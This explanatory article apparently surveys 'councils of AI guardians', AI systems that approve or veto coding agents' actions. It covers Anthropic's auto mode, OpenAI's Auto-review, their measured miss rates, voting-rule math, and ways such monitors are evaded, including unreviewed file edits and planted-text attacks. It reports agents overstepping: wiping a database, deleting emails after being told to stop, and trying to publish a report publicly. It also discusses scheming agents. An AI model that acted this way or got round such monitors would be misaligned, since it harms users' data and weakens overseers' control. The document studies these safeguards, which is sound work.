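# Councils of AI guardians: AI systems that approve or veto the decisions of other AI systems

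## What a council of AI guardians is and where the idea came from

A council of AI guardians is a group of AI systems that reviews another AI system's proposed actions before they happen. The council can allow an action, block it, or pass the decision to a person. Such reviews matter more than they used to because AI systems now run commands, send messages and change files on computers, often with nobody watching each step.

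When a company's shared server is running out of disk space, an employee might ask an AI system to free some up. The system proposes deleting a folder of old exports that nobody has opened for months. Before the command runs, three other AI systems each receive the employee's request, a description of the server and the exact command. Two find nothing wrong, but the third finds that the payroll program reads one file in that folder every December, and votes to block the command.

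A rule written beforehand determines whether the folder is deleted. One objection may be enough to block the command, but if the rule requires two, the folder is deleted and the payroll department discovers the loss in December. The company could also have chosen a rule that sends any split vote to the server's administrator, along with the command, the votes and the third system's reason for objecting.

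Real agents have made worse deletions than this one. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes two. In April 2026 a company founder reported that a coding agent had wiped the firm's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Two months earlier an agent began mass-deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after Yue told it to stop. Lambert argues that the agents were left to enforce their own restrictions, since an instruction not to delete things is just more input text, which the model may not follow. Lambert's remedy was to wrap the model in ordinary code, while a council uses other AI systems as the outside check.

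### The terms

The system that tries to delete the folder is the *agent*. Each of the three systems that judge the command before it takes effect is a *guardian*. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a typical guardian. It receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Two or more guardians form a *council* when a fixed rule, called the *voting rule*, combines their votes. For example, the rule might block an action if one of three guardians objects, or only if two do.

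Sending the decision to the administrator is called *escalation*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement that always refuses some actions, always allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Deleting a folder that has no backup, for example, can't be undone, whatever the folder holds.

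Guardians can hold *veto power* or *approval power*, which discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish. Suppose an AI system decides to delete a folder to free disk space. With veto power, the deletion goes ahead unless the council stops it. With approval power, it goes ahead only if the council approves it. The difference matters little when every guardian answers promptly, but it matters a great deal when one crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. A veto arrangement then lets the deletion go ahead, while an approval arrangement blocks it and the disk fills up.

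A guardian's *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Suppose an agent asks for 1,000 deletions, ten of them dangerous, and a guardian lets two of the ten through and stops 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20 percent and its false-block rate is 10 percent, but 99 of the 107 deletions it stops are harmless. False blocks like these take time to review, and they can also reduce safety, because an administrator who has to clear them all by hand will probably not read the next one very closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue.

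Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a trial in which the single guardian in its coding agent stopped 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11 percent. A council's miss rate and false-block rate depend on its voting rule as well as its members, so they can't be calculated from one guardian's results alone.

### The Etzionis' proposal

The name "AI Guardians" comes from Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who was running the Allen Institute for AI at the time. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), they called for a second layer of AI systems to monitor the operational ones, such as the programs that drive a car or grant a loan.

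They proposed AI guardians because they thought people could not keep up with operational AI systems. These systems keep learning after launch, so testing them beforehand gives only weak evidence of how they will behave later. A self-driving car, for example, might learn from the traffic around it that nobody respects the speed limit. The systems also make many choices without human input, and they are opaque, sometimes even to the people who programmed them.

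*Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) illustrates the opacity of AI programs with an imagined lawsuit. A bank has told the supplier of its loan program that the program must not use race or any proxy for race, such as zip code. African American applicants with good credit scores are still refused loans, and they sue. The court needs to know whether the bank secretly ordered the discrimination or the program learned from the data to use race as a convenient proxy, because the law treats deliberate harm more severely. No human expert can tell by examining the program, so the court needs another AI program to examine it.

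*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a later essay in Issues in Science and Technology, gives speed as another reason to have AI systems oversee other AI systems. If a child runs into the target area of an autonomous weapon, only another AI system could call off the strike in time.

The Etzionis proposed many jobs for their guardians. An interrogator would work out why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing. An auditor would check whether financial-planning software steers customers toward products its developers have a stake in. A monitor in the self-driving car would check that the car's learning had not led it to break the law. An enforcer would warn a military contractor if hackers kept breaking into its computers. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance. "Ethics bots" would infer a person's moral preferences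 from records of past behavior and steer that person's devices accordingly.

Most of this inspection happens after the fact. Only the monitor in the car and the overseer of the weapon can stop an action before it does harm, so they are the true precursors of the guardians on the server.

The Etzionis thought a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, and compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is quite reliable and far simpler than the wiring it protects. They also wrote that guardians would have to become smarter as operational programs improved. Both can be true, but the comparison makes a guardian's job look easier than it is. A breaker trips when one quantity, electric current, reaches a set value, whereas a guardian could not tell from any single number that payroll needs a file. The Etzionis also held that guardians have no motives or interests of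 their own, which would make them safer with private data than human inspectors, but they assumed this and offered no test of it.

An obvious objection is that a court or company learns nothing when one opaque program checks another. The later essay argues that oversight programs have a different purpose from operational ones, that people would stop using unreliable ones as they do unreliable auditors, and that a third layer could oversee the second. These replies don't settle who oversees the last layer, and the Etzionis acknowledged, "We have no new answer to this question". The best they could hope for was an easily found off-switch that would let people shut down both operational and oversight programs.

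The off switch is a blunter tool than it sounds. On the server, it would let the administrator shut down the agent and all three guardians, but that wouldn't settle whether the folder should be deleted. *Keeping AI Legal* allows for an oversight program that could pull a car to the side of the road if a passenger takes over the controls and drives dangerously. According to a footnote, this is compatible with human control because people can always stop using the car. The switch therefore lets people stop using a system, but not necessarily keep using it without the guardian. Guardians are also supposed to be needed because no person can follow a fast, opaque, constantly changing system. If so, it is hard to see how a person will know when to use the switch.

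In the R Street Institute's *Experts*, Caleb Watney, a technology policy associate at a Washington think tank, instead suggests publishing the guardians' inputs and workings, so that "everyone watches the watcher". Outsiders could then find flaws, but presumably so could anyone who wanted to get a harmful action past the guardian.

The Etzionis pictured layers modeled on workers, supervisors and auditors, with no voting. The version with a single overseer still attracts funding. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero plans to develop an AI that is built to be honest and can serve as a guardrail for other systems.

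### From one guardian to several

The idea of several AI systems checking one another is older than the Etzionis' essays. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990. The people who developed the idea were worried about AI systems that deliberately mislead their users, a more serious problem than cars that pick up bad habits. If an agent can mislead its users, a guardian can too, so a single guardian may offer very little protection.

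Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sketched one such scheme in *Delegating to a mixed crowd*. It involves ten programs of human-level ability, of which perhaps one or two are helpful and the others may be malicious. Each program has a budget of points. Any program can propose an action and claim that the person in charge would approve of it. Any other program can challenge that claim, in which case the two argue and the person decides which is right. The action goes ahead unless a challenge succeeds, in which case the challenger takes points from the proposer.

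If the same ten programs decided by majority vote, eight malicious members would always outvote two honest ones. Christiano's scheme needs only one honest challenger with a good argument, but it also needs a person who can judge arguments that may be constant, very complicated and conducted by extremely smart parties, while spending almost no time on them. Christiano hoped that the programs could bet points on what the person would end up believing, so that attention went only to serious disagreements, but did not claim to know whether this would work.

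*Bureaucracy of AIs*, a forum post, describes a system that divides work among AIs. Manager AIs split up a problem, solvers work on the parts, collators assemble the results and inspectors check everyone. Police AIs watch the messages between them for encryption or hidden signals, and people read a small sample. The safety argument is roughly that a single defector does less harm in a bureaucracy, because the other AIs will discover and report it. Even if tests leave the developers 99 percent confident that an AI will not turn on them, the remaining 1 percent risk is far too high if they rely on one powerful system for hundreds of tasks.

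That works if the 1 percent applies to each member independently. It may instead reflect doubt about the underlying model, and JustisMills, whose review comments on the draft appear in the post, took the plan to mean dozens of copies of one model. In that case the members could all be sound or all be unsound, and adding members would give no extra protection.

JustisMills also argued that an AI trying to perform well has a reason to gain influence over the colleagues who check its work, as far as it can without the police noticing. The post replied that every member has a fixed role and is shut down when the task ends, so none of them will flatter a boss for a promotion. This does not fully answer the objection, since an AI could want a lenient inspector for the length of one task. JustisMills also expected the sample that people read to be too small to be useful. The post proposed reading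 a large share during training and less afterwards, which works only if the AIs never learn to tell training from real use. The post fully conceded the objection about cost, agreeing that a bureaucracy is more expensive than one model working alone and that a less careful laboratory could get ahead.

One objection to all such schemes is that very capable AI systems would collude against the people they serve. Drexler thinks this conclusion is far too hasty. Collusion gets harder when there are more parties, when a single defector can spoil it, when the parties have different histories and goals, and when they cannot talk freely or build up a record with one another. Engineers can arrange most of these conditions. The company with the full server could take its guardians from three developers, hide each one's vote from the others and wipe their memories between cases, though having only three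 guardians would still count against it on Drexler's list. His argument that developers can make collusion a losing strategy rests on elementary game theory, with no experiment to support it. The builders of a particular council would have to check whether they had done so.

*council-of-ai*, a small open-source project by seanpixel, uses a plain vote. Several language models rate an agent's output, and a veto from any of them flags it. Each judge's instructions give it a different character. The setup uses a single OpenAI key, so all the judges are OpenAI models unless the user changes this.

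### Three separate questions

Arguments about councils often mix up questions that need different kinds of evidence. One question is whether an AI can judge another AI's actions well. Testers can measure this by showing a guardian actions whose danger they already know, then counting the dangerous ones it approves and the safe ones it blocks. The result applies only to that guardian and that kind of action. A guardian that stops nine in ten obviously destructive commands might do much worse when the command deletes a folder that only looks unused.

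A good score for one guardian does not show that adding more would help. Three guardians that overlook the same things protect the server no better than one does, and they cost three times as much. There are fewer measurements of councils than of single guardians because most deployed systems have only one guardian, and many claims about councils come from calculation or from analogy with human committees.

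The last question is whether a council's decision can count as the human oversight that some laws require. The answer depends on who holds authority as well as on error rates. *The red flag for AI?* argues that authority, competence and independence remain essential, but that they should belong to the oversight system as a whole rather than to a human checkpoint inside every decision. The system should also have clear ways to contest a decision and correct it fast. On that view, the server council might count as human oversight. Someone stricter would ask whether the administrator sees only split votes, because then no person would review a deletion that all three guardians wrongly allow.

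## How one guardian reviews an action

In the best-documented systems, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, a single AI guardian reviews a coding agent's proposed commands before they run. Both companies have published how their guardian works and how often it errs, and independent researchers have tested both. Anyone building a council would start with guardians like these.

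Claude Code writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the developer to approve most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, which gives that job to a second AI model. By late 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most interactive sessions.

According to Anthropic, an agent might do something dangerous for four reasons. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. It may also be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic did not see in practice. Anthropic tuned its guardian to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both from its staff's sessions.

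In one of these examples, a developer asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

### Which actions reach the guardian

Ordinary code, with no AI involved, first checks the deletion against fixed rules. The developer may have told Claude Code to always allow, refuse or ask about commands of a certain form. With a few exceptions, Claude Code immediately follows any rule that matches. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as one that allows any command beginning with "python", because a Python script can do almost anything the developer can. Narrower permissions stay in force. Deleting a branch on a server is a kind of push, so under the order of checks that Anthropic documents, this deletion would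 probably get no review if the developer had allowed every "git push" command.

If no rule matches, Claude Code checks whether the action only reads information or edits a file inside the project folder. Both kinds of action normally go ahead without review, so the agent could list the branches. Anthropic exempts project edits because reviewing each one would slow down routine coding, and because version control, which records every saved change, lets the developer inspect them later. This reasoning is sound for source code but weaker for a file that controls something outside the project, such as a list of running jobs.

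The deletion is neither a read nor a project edit, so it goes to the guardian, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

### A fast answer, then a slower one

The guardian first gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow, without reasoning. It is instructed to lean toward blocking. Most actions are allowed at this stage and run immediately. If the answer is yes, the guardian reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

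The instructions have the guardian check the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user wanted. The first list covers irreversible destruction, weakened security, code from untrusted sources and interference with other people's work. It applies to what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the guardian has to judge the script's contents. The exceptions are narrow, such as installing software that the project already lists as required.

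Under the instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches therefore doesn't authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. The proposed command fails because it is destructive and irreversible, the request was vague, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

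### What the guardian is allowed to see

When it decides, the guardian sees the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. It therefore never sees the list of branches the agent worked from.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the guardian into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the branches clearly belong to this developer. It removes the outputs because an attacker's text mainly gets in through them. A separate filter scans outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. To succeed, an attacker has to get past that filter and then steer the agent into an action that seems both harmless and wanted to a guardian that never read the attacker's text.

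Anthropic also tried including the explanations and outputs, but the guardian then did worse on cases of overstepping, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and lets the agent's framing influence the guardian more. When Anthropic showed the guardian only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of the chosen arrangement. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the guardian can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it, or whose job it is.

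Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context more safely. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself now checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the guardian. A similar check determines whether an upload's destination is public. Because ordinary code collects these facts, the agent has much less opportunity to slant them.

### After a denial

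When the guardian blocks the deletion, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or show the developer the list and ask. If the block was a mistake, the agent therefore usually has to retry only once. Anthropic describes an incident at its own offices in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The guardian blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

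The developer can lift many blocks by replying in the conversation, but Anthropic requires the reply to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block on force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code, unless the developer also says which branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the developer says.

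If a developer writes "don't push" in the conversation, the guardian will block pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the guardian relies on rereading the conversation each time it reviews an action, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortening removes that message, the guardian may stop enforcing the prohibition. A developer who wants to guarantee that pushes are blocked has to write a fixed rule.

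After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides. An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, auto mode ended the process in that case. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. That suits a long job that has hit a few false blocks, but it also lets an agent pursuing one result keep proposing variations, and the guardian could make a mistake on each one.

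If the guardian gives no readable answer, Claude Code blocks the action. An action that reaches the guardian therefore runs only if the guardian approves it, but the guardian can't block the reads and edits that skip its review.

### The trade between misses and false blocks

Anthropic tested the guardian on three sets of actions in March 2026, before and after adding the reasoning stage.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
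|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overstepping actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage looks only at actions that the first has flagged. It can overturn a block but never an approval, so adding it can only reduce false blocks and increase misses. (The same logic applies when several guardians vote and more than one must object.)

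Anthropic had a strong reason to accept this tradeoff. A person has to step in after twenty blocks. False blocks alone would reach that limit after an average of about 235 harmless actions with only the fast filter, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That tradeoff is reasonable if the extra dangerous action deletes a scratch folder, but not if it deletes a company's customer database.

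The 17 percent figure is also imprecise because it is based on nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overstepping that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which tends to make results better than they would be on new cases.

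In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guardian correctly recognized that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but then decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the guardian took this as permission to force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the guardian treated that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

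This makes the guardian's job harder than spotting dangerous commands. The same deletion can be what one user wanted and a disaster for another, and the difference may depend on something neither of them typed. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for those who read every command carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

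Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find weaknesses in the guardian. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guardian more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the guardian on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

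The results on unseen attacks are the better evidence, because they show that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. Neither percentage measures how often the guardian misses dangerous actions in ordinary use, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7 percent that way. The attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas the 52 actions from March came from agents trying to help. Anthropic also published no false-block rate for the hardened version with these results, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions of all kinds, including safe ones.

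### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. It must ask permission to do anything else. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a guardian instead of the user. The guardian never sees routine work inside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Without the guardian, a person would have had to review the other 720. The guardian approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

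The guardian in Auto-review sees more than the one in auto mode. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it sees the user's messages and the agent's visible progress updates, commands and command outputs. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. The guardian can also make read-only lookups, although it rarely does. This access lets it check who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it, but also exposes it to text that the agent or an attacker may have written to influence it.

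Denials work much as they do in auto mode. The agent receives the guardian's reasons and must find a materially safer course or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the guardian reviews the retry too and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

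OpenAI's own tests produced figures in the same range as Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues report that the guardian denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overstepping actions, a miss rate of 9.7 percent. These actions involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The guardian also denied 99.3 percent of synthetic attacks in which planted text led the agent to run hostile code or send data out. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2 percent. The developers attribute most of the extra misses to actions that weren't serious enough to block, and say their researchers often agreed with the guardian.

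The guardian approved 99.1 percent of the real requests that users had approved. People approve nearly everything they are asked about, so the guardian may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9 percent, and its false-block rate may be lower than that figure.

Anthropic commissioned a test that compared the two products directly. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with planted text meant to hijack the agent. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence of how well the guardian works, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded without one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent with Auto-review, so Auto-review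 stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review's guardian into approving commands, and the developers don't expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. The paper also says that Auto-review should not be understood as protection against "model scheming", in which an agent strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the guardian doesn't review its actions.

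The same limit applies at least partly to auto mode. Anthropic notes that a guardian that judges only actions can still stop an agent with concealed motives if the action breaks a rule. But a scheming agent would presumably choose actions that don't break rules, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project at all.

### Independent tests with unclear permissions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, reported a much worse result for auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. They varied how specific each request was, how many things it might cover and how much was at stake. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch in each case. For example, when asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812",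 the agent could cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them exceeded what the answer key allowed. Of those 142, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81 percent. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, a false-block rate of about 20 percent. The agent completed 32.8 percent of tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7 percent with no permission checks.

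Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the guardian. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often opened the project file that listed them and deleted the entries directly. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project from review, so these changes went unchecked. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files, and 51 of those 93 were out of bounds. Editing the file was the easiest way left to do the job, so the agent could avoid review without intending to.

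Even among the 160 actions the guardian did review, it missed 64 of 91 dangerous ones, or 70 percent, and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones. It seemed to react more to how sweeping a command looked than to whether the user had authorized it. It tended to scrutinize commands that deleted several branches at once, but rarely those that deleted a single branch belonging to somebody else. When the target was a live system rather than a test system, the overall miss rate fell from 88 to 75 percent, but the false-block rate rose from 9 to 35 percent.

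Anthropic's 17 percent and this 81 percent come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected actions that a person had already recognized as overstepping. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets with almost identical names side by side, and they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Their test also covers only one agent model and four artificial settings, with one run per request. Another AI model labeled the actions. A person checked 50 of those labels and agreed with 44, and changing the six disputed ones would barely have moved the miss rate.

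Yang, Zhou and colleagues give a more specific explanation in a November 2026 follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and through Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Qwen team. They set Codex to review commands that changed something, even inside its sandbox. The guardians missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Codex and Qwen Code, the guardian blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

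The researchers then checked whether the guardians could have known that the actions were forbidden. In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that the agent had broken appeared nowhere in the user's request or in the output of earlier commands. For instance, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only files belonging to the user, when the request had never mentioned ownership. Much of the high miss rate therefore reflects guardians' failure to guess unstated rules. These misses still matter, because real users also leave rules unstated, and an agent that breaks one can still do harm, such as deleting a colleague's files.

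Yang and colleagues next added one statement to each request, identifying the environment, owner and part of the project it covered. They submitted the same actions to the same guardians again.

| Guardian | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
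| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together. Making a guardian stricter or more lenient exchanges one for the other, as Anthropic's second stage did, but giving it the missing rule can reduce both. (The first column differs a little from the earlier counts because the guardians are inconsistent. On three passes over the same 24 actions, Claude Code's missed 13, 10 and then 16.)

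Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. In Codex, a more capable guardian missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions, while the usual one missed 77 on the same pass. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's guardian to Claude Opus 5.5, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. This drop was not evidence of better judgment, because the new model refused to answer in every one of the 197 cases that reached its reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

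The experiment also measured the effect of hiding command outputs. Using a common procedure with several models, the researchers looked at job cancellations, where the command often contains only an identifying number and the owner's name appears in an earlier output. When the guardians were told the limits but could not see the outputs, they missed 60 percent of forbidden cancellations. When they could see the outputs, they missed 4 percent. This is the "job abc123" problem that Anthropic accepted in exchange for protection from planted text. The result suggests that passing on a few verified facts, such as a job's owner, would be worthwhile. It doesn't show that Anthropic chose wrongly, because Yang and colleagues did not test planted text aimed at the guardian.

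Codex's guardian made a different mistake, even when the limits were stated. It rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low rating for authorization. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. This fits OpenAI's description of its policy, which lets the guardian approve an action because it is low-risk or because the user has sufficiently authorized it. Such a policy lets agents work with fewer interruptions, but it will sometimes let an agent tamper with things that the guardian has correctly judged to be off limits.

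Stating the limits also changed the agents' behavior. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks from the beginning, for a total of 384 runs, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action, which left the guardians nothing to catch. But the researchers had taken the limits from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. A developer who types "clean up old branches" has no answer key and may not consider who owns the branches until one has been deleted.

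## How the guardians' votes are combined

Auto mode and Auto-review each rely on one guardian, whose answer decides whether an action runs. A council has several guardians, so it needs a rule for combining their votes. A council of the same three guardians can be strict or lax, depending on how many of them must object to block an action.

### Four voting rules

One of the three guardians objected to deleting the old exports on the full server. That objection blocks the deletion if one is enough, but not if a majority or all three guardians must object. Under a fourth rule, the council acts only on unanimous votes and refers split votes to the administrator, who would decide this case.

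The one guardian that objected was right in this case, but if it had confused the folder with another one, the strictest rule would have blocked a useful cleanup. The best rule therefore depends on how often guardians make each kind of mistake and how much harm each kind does.

### How the rules change the error rates

Suppose each of n guardians has a miss rate m and a false-block rate f, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough to block an action, a dangerous action gets through only when every guardian misses it, so the council's miss rate is mⁿ. A harmless action gets through only when every guardian approves it, so the false-block rate is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If all the guardians must object to block an action, the miss rate is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ and the false-block rate is fⁿ.

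In general, when k of the n guardians must object:

miss rate = Σ C(n, j) (1 − m)ʲ mⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

false-block rate = Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Here j is the number of guardians that object, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j guardians out of n.

For example, three guardians might review 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. Each guardian has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, missing 17 percent of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4 percent of safe ones.

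| Voting rule | Miss rate | False-block rate | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian alone | 17% | 0.4% | 3.4 | 40 |
| Three guardians, one objection blocks | 0.49% | 1.2% | 0.1 | 119 |
| Three guardians, two must object | 7.7% | 0.005% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three guardians, all must object | 42.8% | under 0.00001% | 8.6 | under 0.001 |

These figures are only an illustration. The error rates come from a single guardian, not a council, and the 20 dangerous actions are invented. The figures also assume that the guardians' errors are independent. If the three guardians always made the same mistakes, they would miss 17 percent of dangerous actions under every rule.

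If split votes go to a person, the administrator has to review about 128 actions, of which eight or nine are dangerous. Whether this is safer than majority rule depends on the administrator. Someone who misses 17 percent of those dangerous actions would bring the total number of misses to 1.5, the same as under majority rule. With three guardians, majority rule always has the same error rates as sending split votes to a reviewer who is as good as one guardian. Escalation therefore prevents more misses than majority rule only if the person judges the disputed cases better than a guardian would.

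The rules also differ in how many reviews they require. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), an economic study of how organizations select projects, distinguishes between reviewers who all judge every proposal and reviewers who work in sequence. If three guardians work in sequence and all must object to block an action, the system can stop at the first approval, so 10,000 actions need about 10,070 reviews. If one objection is enough, nearly every action needs all three guardians, for about 29,800 reviews. Anthropic's auto mode reduces reviews in the first way. Its slower stage checks only the actions that a fast filter has flagged, and the system blocks an action only if both stages object. This is a case of the most lenient rule with measured results, although both votes come from the same model.

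### Condorcet's theorem and the wrong target

People who build AI councils sometimes justify majority voting with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. GenLayer, a blockchain project in which several AI models vote, cites it as the basis of its design.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives conditions under which adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each voter is right 83 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 92 percent of the time, and in a group of five, 96 percent.

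A version of the theorem that treats dangerous and harmless actions separately is more useful for guardians. It requires each guardian to be right more than half of the time on each kind of action. Suppose a guardian catches only 40 percent of dangerous actions but blocks just 1 percent of harmless ones. Its objections are informative, but a majority vote of three such guardians would catch only 35 percent of dangerous actions. If one objection were enough to block an action, they would catch 78 percent.

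Some guardians are too weak for any voting rule to help. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's guardian objected to 30 percent of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 32 percent of the harmless ones. Collecting more votes like these would not help a council identify dangerous actions.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem is about how often the majority is right, which is a poor measure of a council when dangerous actions are rare. In the example's 10,000 actions, a guardian that approved everything would make 20 mistakes. The single guardian in the table makes about 43, and the council in which one objection blocks an action makes 119. Accuracy therefore ranks the guardian that approves everything first and the council last, even though the council misses the fewest dangerous actions.

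The ranking reverses when errors are weighted by the harm they do. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks, approving everything does as much harm as 20,000 false blocks, compared with about 1,540 for majority rule and about 220 for letting a single objection block a decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* applies the same reasoning to an emergency department. Sending a critically ill patient to the waiting room is far worse than examining a healthy one too soon, so the designers bias the reviewing AI toward treating cases as urgent.

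### When another veto is worth having

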